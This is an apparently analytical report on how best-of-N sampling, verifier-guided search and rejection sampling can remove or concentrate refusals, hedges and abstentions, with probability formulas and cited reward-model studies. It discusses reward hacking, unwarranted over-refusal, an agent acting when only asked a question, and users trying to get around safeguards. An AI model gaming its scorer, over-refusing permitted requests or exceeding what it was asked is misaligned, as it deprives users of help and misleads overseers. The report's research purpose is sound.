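# Do Best-of-N Selection and Verifier-Guided Search Systematically Remove Cautious Responses?

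## How systems sample, score and choose responses, and what counts as caution

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, usually drawing each token at random from a probability distribution, so the same prompt can produce different responses, some better than others. Many AI systems use this variation by generating several candidates, scoring each with a second model or a checking program, and returning the one that scores highest. This often improves quality, but it can also change which kinds of response reach the user. This report focuses on cautious responses: refusals, hedged answers, admissions of ignorance, and an agent's decision to stop and ask before it deletes something.

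### One prompt through best-of-N

The simplest version of the procedure is best-of-N sampling. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) describe it as a three-line algorithm that draws N responses independently from the model, gets a score for each, and returns the one with the highest score.

Suppose a user asks whether it is safe to take ibuprofen with blood pressure tablets, and the system samples four candidate responses. The responses in this example are made up, and so are their scores, which come from the first row of a table in *Rejection Sampling*, a chapter of Lambert's textbook on training models from human feedback.

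| Candidate | Score |
|---|---|
| "Yes, that's fine." | 0.7 |
| "I can't give medical advice." | 0.3 |
| "Probably fine for a day or two, but ibuprofen can raise blood pressure, so ask a pharmacist." | 0.5 |
| "I don't know. It depends which tablets you take." | 0.2 |

The system returns "Yes, that's fine", and the user never sees the other three responses. A pharmacist would probably have preferred the one that mentions blood pressure. That response would have won if its score had been swapped with the winner's, because sampling, scoring and choosing don't inherently favour bold or cautious responses. Any bias comes from the scorer, and N determines how many responses there are to choose from.

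### What the scorer measures

The most common scorer for open-ended chat is a reward model. As Lambert, in *Reward Modeling*, explains, developers start from pairs of responses to the same prompt in which someone has marked the better one. They then train a language model with a small extra output layer to give the preferred response the higher number. The usual training objective, the Bradley-Terry model, turns the gap between two scores into a probability that a person would prefer response A to response B:

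$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Only the difference between two scores affects the probabilities, so adding 10 to every score changes none of them. A hedged answer's score of 0.5 is therefore meaningful only when compared with the score of another response to the same prompt. If the scores in the table came from such a model, the gap between 0.7 and 0.5 would mean the model predicts that people prefer the flat "yes" in about 55% of comparisons. Best-of-N still returns the flat "yes" every time that pool comes up. A scorer that rates hedged answers only slightly lower can therefore prevent them from ever being selected from some pools.

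A verifier checks or estimates whether a response is correct. Some verifiers are programs that compare a number with an answer key or run code against its tests. Others are learned models. Lambert describes the common kind, the outcome reward model, which developers train on solutions labelled 1 if the final answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. It outputs a probability that a solution is correct. Because the labels depend only on the final answer, flawed reasoning that reaches the right answer counts as a success. The labels also don't have a separate value for declining to answer, so a solution that ends in "I don't know" either gets a 0, like a wrong answer, or is left out of the training data.

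A best-of-N system may discard an "I don't know" before scoring it. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (Hariri, Chen and colleagues, 2026) formalises best-of-N for tasks with a definite answer. In its version, the system first extracts an answer from each candidate, then ranks only the candidates where extraction succeeded. An admission of ignorance on a maths problem contains no answer to extract, so a system built this way would drop it before ranking, unless its designers had given abstention its own answer code.

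Process reward models score a response step by step. Annotators mark each step of a worked solution as correct, neutral or incorrect, and the model learns to predict those marks. Lambert notes that each mark applies to the step itself and does not necessarily indicate whether the solution is on the right path.

The remaining kind of scorer, the judge, is a general language model instructed to compare or grade responses, usually with no special training for the task. Lambert reprints the prompt from MT-Bench, an early and influential test of chat models, which instructs the judge to weigh "helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity, and level of detail". The list doesn't include harm or honesty about uncertainty. A two-line refusal would earn little credit if a judge applied these criteria literally, but only testing can show how judges score refusals in practice.

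The distinction between a judge and a verifier is not always clear. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026) say that a judge forms an overall opinion, while a verifier confirms that something is correct. Yet their verifier is also a general language model, prompted to rate the correctness of an agent's work from 1 to 20. They change how the system calculates the score. An ordinary judge outputs its single most likely grade, which left 27% of comparisons tied on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. Kwok and colleagues instead average all the possible grades, weighted by their probabilities, which breaks most ties.

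Their results also give an idea of how good a current scorer is. In its best configuration, the verifier scored a successful attempt above a failed attempt at the same task about 78% of the time, which is useful but far from perfect. Learned scorers are proxies for quality, and a larger candidate pool creates more chances for a response they overrate to be chosen. Huang and colleagues demonstrate this effect, called reward hacking, on grade-school maths problems. As N grew, accuracy first rose and then fell, while the reward model's score for the chosen response stayed high. This matters for caution because an imperfect scorer might overrate overconfident wrong answers.

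### Scoring before the response is finished

Best-of-N scores responses only after they are complete. Two older families of search algorithms score partial responses and use the scores to allocate further computation.

Beam search keeps a fixed number of unfinished responses, say four. It extends each of them in several ways, scores all the extensions, keeps the best four and repeats until the responses are complete. In the classic form, the score is the text's probability under the model, but a process reward model or another learned scorer can replace it.

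Tree search treats possible continuations as branches and can move between them. One variant always extends the highest-scoring unfinished response in the tree. Another, Monte Carlo tree search, divides its effort between branches that have scored well and branches it has rarely tried, and uses the results to update the scores of earlier steps. Both variants discard unpromising beginnings, and Hariri and colleagues point out that once a search has cut off every route to a response, no later computation can recover it.

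### Where this happens today

Lambert writes that the "Pro" tiers of chat models often use techniques related to best-of-N. Companies do not always explain how these tiers work. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes GPT-5.5 Pro as the same underlying model as GPT-5.5, run with parallel computation. That description is compatible with either ranking candidates or merging them. Doshi (2025), in *Gemini 3 Deep Think is now available in the Gemini app*, describes Google's Deep Think mode as exploring several hypotheses at once, which is also compatible with either method.

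OpenAI generally treats safety results for GPT-5.5 as strong proxies for GPT-5.5 Pro, and tests Pro separately where it judges that the setting could materially change the risk. If Pro does select by score, using these proxies depends on the assumption that selection leaves the rate of cautious responses roughly unchanged.

Coding tools are more explicit. Version 2.2 of Cursor's code editor introduced a judge that evaluates each solution and picks the best after all the agents working in parallel on a task have finished. Cursor's *3.0 · Changelog* lists a command named after best-of-N, which runs one task across several models and compares the outcomes. A parent agent comments on the results, and the user chooses. OpenAI's coding agent Codex also offers several responses per task for the user to choose from, according to a company post quoted in *Codex generates multiple responses simultaneously*.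 When the user makes the final choice, a scorer's bias can affect it only through the advice the scorer gives.

Selection appeals to agent developers because a verifier can pick out a successful attempt from several. Kwok and colleagues report that a perfect verifier choosing among all the attempts on the public Terminal-Bench leaderboard would find a success for 98.9% of the tasks. Their own verifier, choosing among several attempts, reached 86.5% on Terminal-Bench and 78.2% on SWE-Bench Verified, a collection of real software issues.

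Developers also use the procedure to choose training data, a method called rejection sampling. They generate several responses per prompt, keep those a reward model ranks highest and train the model further on them. Lambert lists Llama 2 Chat and Anthropic's early "helpful and harmless" assistant among the systems built this way. If the ranking step removes refusals, the model trains on fewer of them and would probably produce fewer later, even without ranking.

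### Four kinds of caution

"Cautious response" is an umbrella term for behaviours that a scorer may treat quite differently.

- A refusal declines a request, usually on grounds of harm or policy: "I won't help write that threat."
- A hedge gives an answer but marks it as uncertain: "I think the treaty dates from 1648, but I'd check."
- An abstention gives no answer, because the model does not know or because the question cannot be answered: "I don't know who won that match."
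- A conservative action is an agent's choice to stop, ask, wait or take the lower-risk step. An agent told to free up disk space might ask before deleting a folder it did not create.

OpenAI tests directly for conservative actions. The GPT-5.5 card covers evaluations of whether the model avoids accidentally destroying users' work and whether it asks for confirmation while operating a computer. The model was better than earlier versions at avoiding destructive actions. But in a separate study of internal coding sessions, OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 was more prone than its predecessor to act when the user had only asked a question. This suggests that an agent can improve at one kind of restraint while getting worse at another.

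The distinctions matter because scorers respond to different features of a response. A program that compares the final answer with a key ignores tone, so a correct answer passes whether it is hedged or blunt, but an abstention cannot pass. A reward model trained on human preferences responds to wording, so it might give the hedged answer a lower score and a well-explained abstention a high one.

Whether losing a cautious response is bad depends on whether the caution was warranted, meaning that a well-informed observer would want it in that case. Compare two prompts:

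- "Which cleaning products must I never mix, in case I gas myself?"
- "Which cleaning products should I mix to gas my flatmate?"

The two requests share most of their words, and full answers to them would share most of their facts. Refusing the request about the flatmate is warranted, but refusing the other is unwarranted and leaves someone less safe than a plain answer would. Selection helps the user when it replaces that second refusal with a good answer.

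Whether a refusal is warranted depends mostly on the prompt, so the refusals in one candidate pool tend to be all warranted or all unwarranted. Hedges can be mixed, with a sensible hedge on a shaky claim and a pointless one on a well-established fact in the same pool. Labelling is error-prone even for professionals with a written policy. GPT-5.5 scored 0.868 on OpenAI's hate-speech evaluation, down from 0.943 for the previous model. OpenAI traced the low score to requests to translate text containing disallowed content. Its policies permit such translations, but the evaluation had counted them as failures to be cautious.

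### The survival ratio

The survival ratio is the share of cautious responses among those selected, divided by their share among those sampled. Suppose a system draws 16 candidates for each of 1,000 prompts. If 20% of the 16,000 candidates but only 5% of the 1,000 returned responses are refusals, the survival ratio for refusals is 0.05 / 0.20 = 0.25. Picking candidates at random would give a ratio of 1 on average, so a lower ratio means that selection removes cautious responses and a higher one means that it concentrates them.

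A single survival ratio over all prompts can mislead because it doesn't separate warranted refusals from unwarranted ones. For example, two hypothetical systems might each receive equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests, with refusals making up 80% of the candidates for the harmful requests and 20% for the harmless ones. System A returns refusals to 80% of the harmful requests and none of the harmless ones. System B returns refusals to 60% of the harmful requests and 20% of the harmless ones. Both have an overall survival ratio of 0.8, but System A has removed only unwarranted refusals, which is about the best possible result, while System B has removed only warranted ones.

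The ratio is also uninformative when the candidates are all refusals or all answers. If all 16 are refusals, the system returns a refusal however the scorer ranks them. A test set full of blatantly harmful requests can therefore show a ratio near 1 even if the scorer scores refusals lower than answers, because the candidates rarely include an answer. The useful prompts are those that the model sometimes refuses and sometimes answers.

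Best-of-N and verifier-guided search remove caution "systematically" if the survival ratio stays below 1 across different prompts, scorers and values of N. A low ratio under one badly trained reward model would be a fault in that model. A low ratio is worrying when the caution was warranted. Detecting this requires a record of the whole candidate pool, with each candidate labeled for whether it was cautious and whether it should have been. Much of the available evidence is less direct. For example, a study may measure how often a scorer ranks a refusal below an answer in a pairwise comparison, which leaves the reader to infer what would happen in a pool of 16.

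## The arithmetic of selection: when a minority response survives ranking

The survival ratio depends on how often the model writes cautious responses, how the scorer ranks them and how many candidates there are to rank. Anyone who knows all three can calculate the ratio with elementary probability. The worked examples below use made-up inputs. Measured numbers appear with their sources.

### The chance that a cautious response wins

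Take a single prompt, and suppose each of the N candidates is cautious with probability p, independently of the others. Let $f_C(s)$ be the probability density of a cautious response's score. Let $F_C(s)$ and $F_A(s)$ be the chances that a cautious response and any other response, respectively, score below s. Ignoring ties, the chance that best-of-N returns a cautious response is

$$P_N = N p \int f_C(s)\,\big[\,p F_C(s) + (1-p) F_A(s)\,\big]^{N-1}\, ds$$

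The integral adds up the chance that a cautious response wins at each possible score s. Any of the N candidates could be the winner, that candidate is cautious with probability p, and a cautious candidate scores s with density $f_C(s)$. The bracket is the chance that a given other candidate scores below s, and all N − 1 others must do so. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves a matching formula for models with finitely many possible responses. The chance of returning a particular response is $F^N - (F^-)^N$, where F is the chance that a random sample scores no higher than that response and $F^-$ is the chance that it scores strictly lower.

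In three cases the integral reduces to something simple. The percentages are for a prompt that the model refuses 90% of the time.

| How the scorer ranks refusals | Chance of returning one | N = 16 | N = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always below other responses | $p^N$ | 18.5% | 0.12% |
| No differently from other responses | $p$ | 90% | 90% |
| Always above other responses | $1-(1-p)^N$ | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

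In the first row, a refusal is selected only if every candidate is a refusal, so a single answer among 64 candidates is chosen over 63 refusals. Even a behaviour that appears in a large majority of samples can therefore almost disappear after selection. In the third row, the scorer's preference is reversed. If the model refused only 10% of the time and the scorer always ranked refusals first, best-of-16 would return a refusal 81% of the time.

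Real scorers fall somewhere between these extremes. For N = 2, one more number is enough. Call it w, the chance that a cautious candidate outscores a non-cautious one. Both candidates are cautious with probability p², and the pool is mixed with probability 2p(1 − p), so

$$P_2 = p^2 + 2p(1-p)\,w$$

Dividing by p gives a survival ratio of p + 2(1 − p)w, which is below 1 exactly when w is below one half. Pairwise tests of scorers, the most common kind of evidence, estimate w, so they show whether the ratio is above or below 1 with two candidates. For larger pools, the same tests can give the wrong direction.

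### Which prompts have something to lose

The formulas apply to one prompt at a time, and using a value of p averaged over many prompts can give badly wrong answers. Suppose a model refuses 90% of the time across a set of harmful prompts, and the scorer always ranks refusals last. If every prompt has p = 0.9, refusals make up 0.12% of what best-of-64 returns. If the model instead always refuses 90% of the prompts and always answers the rest, refusals still make up 90%, because no pool contains both kinds of response.

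Real models seem to be between the two, and closer to the second. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) sampled four open models of 7 to 12 billion parameters on 876 harmful prompts, and had a judge label each response as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. At temperature 1.0, which leaves the model's own token probabilities unchanged, the label varied across five samples for 12.6% to 23.6% of prompts, depending on the model. Some of that variation is noise, because labels also varied for 4.9% to 12.0% of prompts at temperature 0, where the model always takes the most likely token.

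But five samples can also miss minority responses. A prompt with refusal probability p = 0.9 produces five refusals in a row 59% of the time and so looks stable, yet a pool of 16 responses to the same prompt would include at least one non-refusal 81% of the time. The share of prompts whose pools contain both refusals and non-refusals therefore grows with N.

Mixed pools are more common for some subjects than others. For Llama 3.1 8B, Larsen classed 89.3% of copyright-related prompts as unstable, compared with 22% of hacking prompts and none of the 15 about self-harm. If a scorer ranks refusals lower, it would mostly remove them for prompts where the model already refused in some samples and complied in others.

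Developers often raise the temperature to get more varied candidates, which also gives the scorer more chances to replace a refusal. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (Howard, Su and colleagues, 2026) took prompts that seven open models refuse when always choosing the most likely token, then drew ten samples for each at temperature 2.0. Depending on the model, between 14.5% and 38.2% of these prompts produced at least one coherent response that was not a refusal. Most deployed systems probably use lower temperatures than that.

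### Why the average score is not enough

A higher average score for cautious responses is a roughly reliable sign that a scorer won't select against them at N = 2, but it can be quite misleading at N = 16. The winner of a large pool comes from the upper tail, the highest-scoring part of each group, and a group with a good average but little variation may have hardly any upper tail.

Refusals are a plausible example of such a group. Howard and colleagues observed that refusals share a structure and begin in predictable ways, and they used this to build a method for preserving refusals. Their program compares the start of a response with a list of known refusal openings, and on average it needed about one to three tokens to rule out a refusal. If refusals read alike, a scorer will probably give them similar scores, though this is an inference because the experiment measured wording, not scores.

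For an illustration, suppose half of all samples are refusals and every refusal scores exactly 0.5. The answers' scores follow a standard normal distribution, a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A refusal then has the higher average score and beats a randomly chosen answer 69% of the time. It wins the pool whenever the pool contains at least one refusal and no answer above 0.5. Writing Φ(0.5) = 0.691 for the chance that an answer scores below 0.5, the refusal share is

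$$\left(\tfrac12 + \tfrac12\,\Phi(0.5)\right)^N - \left(\tfrac12\,\Phi(0.5)\right)^N \approx 0.846^N - 0.346^N$$

The first row of the table below gives the results. In the second row, the two averages are the same, but refusals vary as much as answers do, with a standard deviation of 1.

| Share of refusals returned | N = 1 | N = 2 | N = 4 | N = 8 | N = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All refusals score 0.5 | 50% | 60% | 50% | 26% | 7% |
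| Refusals average 0.5 but vary like answers | 50% | 57% | 63% | 67% | 71% |

The first row rises and then falls because adding candidates has two opposing effects. Going from one candidate to two makes the pool more likely to contain a refusal, and a refusal usually beats the one answer it might face. Beyond that, extra refusals don't help because they all score 0.5, while every extra answer is another chance to score higher. About 15% of all samples are answers that score above 0.5, and one of these is enough to beat every refusal in the pool. From there, the refusal share halves for roughly every four candidates added.

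In the second row, drawing more refusals does raise the chance that one is selected, because some of them score 2 or 3. Refusals keep their advantage at the top of the score range, so their share keeps growing as N increases. The average gap is the same in both rows, but at N = 16 the second scorer returns refusals ten times as often as the first.

Even a refusal that outscores nearly every answer will usually lose if its score is fixed and N is large enough. Suppose only 1% of answers beat the refusal, and half the samples are refusals as before. Best-of-16 returns a refusal 92% of the time, best-of-64 73% of the time, and best-of-256 only 28% of the time. A developer who tested this system at N = 16 would have little warning that it would usually answer when deployed at N = 256.

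Economists and computer scientists have studied the same effect in hiring and admissions. In *On Fair Selection in the Presence of Implicit Variance*, Emelianov, Gast and colleagues (2020) model two groups of candidates with the same distribution of true quality, where the selector's estimates are noisier for one group than for the other. The group with the less variable estimates is under-represented when the selector takes fewer than half of the candidates and over-represented when it takes more than half. Best-of-N takes one candidate in N, so N = 2 is the boundary. The refusal example follows the same pattern if every refusal scores 0, the average score of the answers. The refusal share then stays at 50% for N = 2, falls to 31% at N = 4 and reaches 1% at N = 16.

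In that hiring model, the losing group is no worse than the winning one, because all the extra spread is error. Emelianov and colleagues show that selecting from both groups at equal rates would raise the average quality of those chosen. That result does not carry over directly to refusals, because the best answer to a harmless question is better than a stock refusal, and the spread among answers partly reflects real differences in quality. On a harmful request, though, answers may vary mainly in fluency and detail. A scorer that rewards those qualities would then rate some answers far above the rest for reasons that have little to do with whether the request should have been answered.

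*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for correct and incorrect responses. It models selection as a competition between the upper tails of the two score distributions. When scores are normally distributed, incorrect responses can dominate selection despite a lower average score if their scores vary enough. Experiments with real reward-model scores were consistent with the theory. Applying the result to caution is an extrapolation, since the paper compares correct and incorrect responses, but the mathematics requires only two groups with different score distributions. The section on safety filters uses the same idea to compare safe and unsafe tails.

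The shape of the scorer's errors matters as well as their size. *Whether or Where?* (2026) simulated best-of-N with different kinds of error added to a true quality score. With normally distributed errors, the quality of the chosen response kept improving up to N = 512. With heavy-tailed errors, where very large mistakes are more common, quality eventually fell as N grew, at every level of correlation between score and quality tested. In simulations where the size of the errors differed between responses, the worst case did worse than picking at random, and one of the failing cases had a rank accuracy of 0.828. A scorer can therefore order most responses correctly and still choose badly, because the winner of a large pool comes from the top of the score range, where the scorer's rare large errors end up.

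### Limits on what selection can do

Best-of-N can multiply the probability of any response, or any group of responses, by at most N. It can return a cautious response only if at least one of the N samples is cautious, and if each sample is cautious with probability p, the chance of that is at most N times p. The limit also follows from the formula of Beirami and colleagues. If the model gives a warranted warning in 0.5% of its samples, best-of-16 can return one at most 8% of the time. The exact figure is 7.7% for a scorer that always prefers the warning.

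Selection can only partly make up for a behaviour that the model hardly ever shows, but it can effectively delete one that the model shows a fifth of the time. With p = 0.2 and N = 16, the survival ratio is about 4.9 if cautious responses always outrank the others. If they always rank below the others, it is 0.2 to the fifteenth power, or about three in a hundred billion.

When the scorer is imperfect, rare caution is also harder to recover. Huang and colleagues use a coverage coefficient C, which grows as the base model becomes less likely to write the responses that an ideal system would return. For an ideal system that returns only cautious responses, in the same proportions as the base model writes them, C equals 1/p. They prove a worst-case result for every method that relies on sampling and scoring: there are tasks on which the method falls short of the ideal by at least

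$$\tfrac14\sqrt{C\,\varepsilon^2}$$

where ε² is the scorer's mean squared error. If caution appears in 1% of samples and ε is 0.1, this minimum is 0.25 on the scale of the quality score. It is a statement about the worst task and need not describe a typical one, but a larger pool does not remove it.

The third limit concerns the whole distribution of responses. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. If the model produces response y with probability π(y) and best-of-N returns it with probability q(y), then

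$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,\pi) = \sum_y q(y)\,\log\frac{q(y)}{\pi(y)}$$

The KL divergence between the returned responses and the model's original distribution is the average, over returned responses, of the logarithm of the factor by which selection changed their probability. It is 0 if selection changes nothing. Beirami and colleagues show that for best-of-N it is at most log N − (N − 1)/N, which many papers had given as its actual value. With natural logarithms, this upper limit is 0.19 for N = 2, 1.84 for N = 16 and 3.17 for N = 64.

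The true KL divergence can be far lower than the old formula gives when a few responses account for most of the probability. In one example, a model has two equally likely outputs, and the scorer always prefers one of them. The other output's share shrinks to 1/2^N, which is the $p^N$ rule with p = 0.5. As N increases, the KL divergence never exceeds log 2, about 0.69, while the old formula's value grows without limit.

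Beirami and colleagues suggest that the limit may help risk-management teams by guaranteeing that a system in use does not drift too far from a safe reference model. But it gives only weak assurance that cautious responses survive. Suppose they make up 5% of a model's output. Removing all of them, while leaving the relative odds of everything else unchanged, produces a KL divergence of −log(0.95), or about 0.05, which is roughly a quarter of what the limit allows for best-of-2. A small divergence shows that most of the distribution is intact, but a rare behaviour can still have been removed entirely.

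### What a perfect scorer would do

Selection need not work against cautious responses. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove that a reward model which orders every pair of responses correctly is optimal for best-of-N. It picks a response with the highest true quality in each pool, so no other way of choosing from that pool can do better. Best-of-N depends only on the order of the scores, but the gaps between them also matter in reinforcement learning from human feedback, where a model trains to increase its reward. Razin and colleagues show that even a perfectly accurate reward model can be a poor teacher in that setting if it gives likely responses nearly equal scores.

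A perfect scorer would therefore make warranted caution more common and unwarranted caution rarer. Suppose a model refuses a harmful request 20% of the time, and refusing is the right response. With perfect ranking, best-of-16 refuses 97% of the time. If the model also refuses a harmless request 20% of the time, best-of-16 almost never refuses it. The user should want both outcomes, so the empirical question is whether real scorers misrank warranted caution.

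The proof takes "true quality" as given. If the standard behind the training data undervalues honest uncertainty, a reward model that matches it perfectly could still discard hedges that a well-informed judge would keep.

Real scorers also make many mistakes on the comparisons that best-of-N requires. Razin and colleagues trained five reward models from a language model with 2.8 billion parameters, using another reward model as a stand-in for human preferences. The five correctly ordered 63% to 76% of pairs from a standard preference dataset, but only 59% to 66% of pairs that the language model itself had written, which is the kind best-of-N has to rank. Larger scorers presumably do better, but accuracy on a public dataset may still overstate how well a scorer ranks a real candidate pool.

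Overall accuracy can also hide a consistent bias against a rare kind of response. If 5% of samples are cautious, only 9.5% of random pairs contain one cautious and one other response. If the cautious response is always the better one, a scorer that ranked all of those pairs wrong and every other pair right would still be 90.5% accurate, but best-of-16 with this scorer would essentially never return a cautious response.

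### When the winners become training data

So far the model has stayed the same, but with rejection sampling, each new round of candidates comes from a model trained on the previous round's winners.

A response's survival depends partly on whether developers keep the best response to each prompt or the highest-scoring responses across all prompts. Lambert describes both options, and in his worked example with five prompts, the second keeps two responses to one prompt and none to another. If the scorer gives refusals low scores, a harmful prompt whose candidates are all refusals would still supply a refusal under the first option, but it could drop out of the training data entirely under the second.

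The N = 2 formula shows how the effect builds up over rounds. Suppose that 20% of responses are cautious, that a cautious response beats another response 30% of the time, and that each retrained model reproduces the share of caution among the winners exactly. The first round gives

$$0.2^2 + 2(0.2)(0.8)(0.3) = 0.136$$

or 13.6%. Feeding 0.136 back into the formula gives 8.9%, and a third round gives 5.7%. After ten rounds the share is below 0.2%. Each round alone is mild, with a survival ratio of 0.68 in the first, and the ratio drifts down towards 2w = 0.6 as caution becomes rarer. Had w been 0.7, the share would have grown to 26%, 34% and 43%, which would be a problem of its own if the prompts were harmless. A search that selects after every step of a response also applies a ratio repeatedly, though within a single response.

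Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, analyse this kind of loop in general. In their model, a curator chooses one of K samples, with higher-scoring samples more likely to win, and the next model trains on the choices. With two samples and one fixed score for each kind of response, their update is exactly the formula above. They prove that each round multiplies the probability of any response by at most K. If training uses only selected samples, the model eventually produces only the responses that had the highest score at the start. *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation* (2025) extends the analysis to curators whose preferences vary randomly and finds that the expected exponential of the reward still rises each round.

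An experiment by Ferbach and colleagues suggests that selection can shrink a group even when the scoring rule doesn't mention it. They repeatedly retrained an image generator on CIFAR-10, which contains small pictures in ten classes such as planes and cats. In each round they generated 50,000 images and kept 2,500, favouring those a classifier labelled with high confidence. The rule didn't mention any class, but the classifier was more confident about some classes than others, and the shares of the ten classes, roughly equal at first, became increasingly unequal. A reward model that gives higher scores to confident or detailed text might reduce caution in the same indirect way, although an image experiment can't show this.

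Mixing in original data counteracted the drift. When Ferbach and colleagues gave real images two-thirds of the weight in each round of training, the class shares stayed roughly even, while the average reward still rose before levelling off. The same mixture limits the decline in the caution example. If two-thirds of each round's training data keeps the original 20% share of cautious responses and one-third comes from the winners, the overall share falls to 17.9% after one round and 17.3% after two, then settles at about 17.2%.

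## Do scorers rank refusals below answers?

Most published evidence on refusals amounts to estimates of w, here the chance that a refusal outscores another response to the same prompt. Reward models learn from human preferences, so the first question is how people react when a model refuses their requests.

### What users and judges prefer

Chatbot Arena is a website where visitors type a prompt, read replies from two anonymous models, and pick the better reply or declare a tie. *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation* (Pasch, 2025) uses 49,938 of these comparisons, all from single-prompt conversations. It excludes longer conversations partly because some users spend them trying to get around a model's safeguards.

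A classifier trained on 3,500 hand-labelled responses then sorted every reply into one of five groups, with 88% accuracy. In ethical refusals, the model declines because of harm, law or morality. In technical refusals, it declines because it lacks an ability or data, such as today's news, so many of these are abstentions in the sense used here. Disclaimers, also split into ethical and technical, state a concern or limit and then answer. All other replies count as ordinary responses. Ethical refusals made up 2.6% of replies and technical refusals 3.2%.

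Pasch then gave the same pairs to two judges, GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that each kind of reply won, lost and tied.

| Won / lost / tied | Users | GPT-4o | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical refusals | 8 / 51 / 41 | 31 / 50 / 19 | 27 / 58 / 15 |
| Technical refusals | 16 / 46 / 39 | 27 / 59 / 14 | 24 / 66 / 9 |
| Ordinary responses | 36 / 33 / 31 | 46 / 44 / 9 | 50 / 47 / 3 |

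Users and both judges ranked refusals below ordinary responses. Ethical refusals won 8% of comparisons judged by users and 31% of those judged by GPT-4o. This gap overstates the disagreement, because ethical refusals lost about equally often with both. Most of the difference is that users declared more ties. Some of those ties were presumably pairs in which both models refused and the user found neither reply useful.

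But users declare more ties on all kinds of responses, so it's fairer to compare each evaluator with its own treatment of ordinary responses. By that measure, the model judges still penalized ethical refusals less than users did. An ethical refusal raised the chance of losing by 18 percentage points with users, 11 with Llama and 6 with GPT-4o.

Pasch's regressions show the same pattern. They control for both replies' length and similarity to the prompt, and for whether the opposing reply was a refusal. An ethical refusal lowered the chance of winning by 32 percentage points with users, 12 with GPT-4o and 23 with Llama, and raised the chance of losing by 27, 6 and 16 points. A technical refusal, in which the model says it is unable to answer, lowered the chance of winning by 20 points with users, 20 with GPT-4o and 29 with Llama. Users therefore penalised ethical refusals more than technical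 ones, while both judges did the reverse. Pasch calls this a moderation bias and suggests that judges trained to refuse harmful requests rate the same behaviour highly, but the study didn't test that explanation.

Part of the raw penalty comes from length, since refusals tend to be short. When users judged, a reply one standard deviation longer than average won about 11 points more often. Best-of-N doesn't correct for length as a regression can, so the raw rates probably better reflect how refusals fare in a candidate pool.

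Counting each tie as half a win, w for ethical refusals is roughly 0.29 with users, 0.41 with GPT-4o and 0.35 with Llama. If a fifth of the candidates were refusals, the N = 2 formula would give survival ratios of about 0.66, 0.85 and 0.75. That is a moderate loss for one round between two candidates, and it would probably be larger in bigger pools.

I would not lean hard on those numbers, a cautious reader might say, and there are good reasons for that.

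Each pair compares replies from two different models, so a refusal may have lost to a reply from a stronger model, whereas best-of-N compares samples from one model. Both judges date from 2024. Most importantly, the data don't record whether a refusal was warranted. A user counts as dissatisfied whether they were refused help with a threat or with a harmless joke, and Pasch takes no position on whether the users or the judges were right.

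Users penalized a response far less for adding a warning than for withholding the answer. They preferred replies with an ethical disclaimer in 38% of comparisons and the competing reply in 34%, about the same as for ordinary responses.

### Tests that mark which refusals are right

Testing whether a scorer penalises warranted refusals requires deciding in advance which refusals are warranted. Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024) did this in *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling* for RewardBench, an early public test of reward models. Each item has a prompt, a better response and a worse one, and the scorer passes if it scores the better response higher.

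In 490 of the safety part's 740 items, the better response is a refusal. The other 250 are harmless prompts that contain alarming words, like "how do I kill a Python process?", and the better response is an answer. A scorer that always preferred the refusal would get 66% of the items right, and one that always preferred the answer would get 34%. It is therefore hard to tell from an overall safety score whether a scorer's mistakes favor refusals or answers, so the two groups need to be examined separately.

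Lambert and colleagues found scorers of every type:

- ArmoRM-Llama3-8B preferred the refusal for all of the harmful prompts from XSTest, the test set that also supplied the harmless ones, and preferred the answer for 87% of the harmless prompts.
- Qwen1.5-14B-Chat, a chat model whose own probabilities served as scores, got 81% of the same harmful prompts right but only 42% of the harmless ones. It preferred an unwarranted refusal more often than not.
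- UltraRM-13B got 95% of the harmless prompts right. On a separate set of 100 dangerous requests, it preferred the refusal only 18 times.

Best-of-N with UltraRM would remove warranted refusals, and with the Qwen model it would add unwarranted ones. The difference seems to come largely from the training data. Two versions of the chat model Zephyr, which differed only in how their developers filtered the preference data, scored 74% and 61% on the safety part. Lambert and colleagues attribute the gap to the removal of refusals from the data.

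RewardBench doesn't control for length and formatting, which matters a lot for refusals. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) addresses this by producing each response in three styles: short, detailed in plain text, and detailed with headings and other formatting. The short safety responses average under 30 tokens and the formatted ones around 400. The scorer then compares every style of the better response with every style of the worse one.

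The safety part of RM-Bench has 284 harmful prompts and 157 harmless but alarming ones. GPT-4o wrote the warranted refusals and the good answers. Liu and colleagues got the unwarranted refusals by giving GPT-4o an instruction that made it over-cautious, and the harmful answers from a version of Llama without safety training.

In a real candidate pool, the refusal is usually plainer than the answers. For each kind of prompt, the table therefore gives the percentage of comparisons the reward model got right, separately for pairs in the same style and for pairs in which the answer is longer or more heavily formatted than the refusal.

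| Reward model | Harmful prompt, same style | Harmful prompt, answer more elaborate | Harmless prompt, same style | Harmless prompt, answer more elaborate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 98.8 | 97.2 | 93.4 | 96.4 |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 97.7 | 95.9 | 80.9 | 86.2 |
| StableLM 2 12B Chat | 99.1 | 99.7 | 38.2 | 40.1 |
| Tülu 2.5 13B, HH-RLHF data | 90.1 | 88.3 | 67.3 | 85.1 |
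| Tülu 2.5 13B, Chatbot Arena data | 45.5 | 8.3 | 76.9 | 89.6 |

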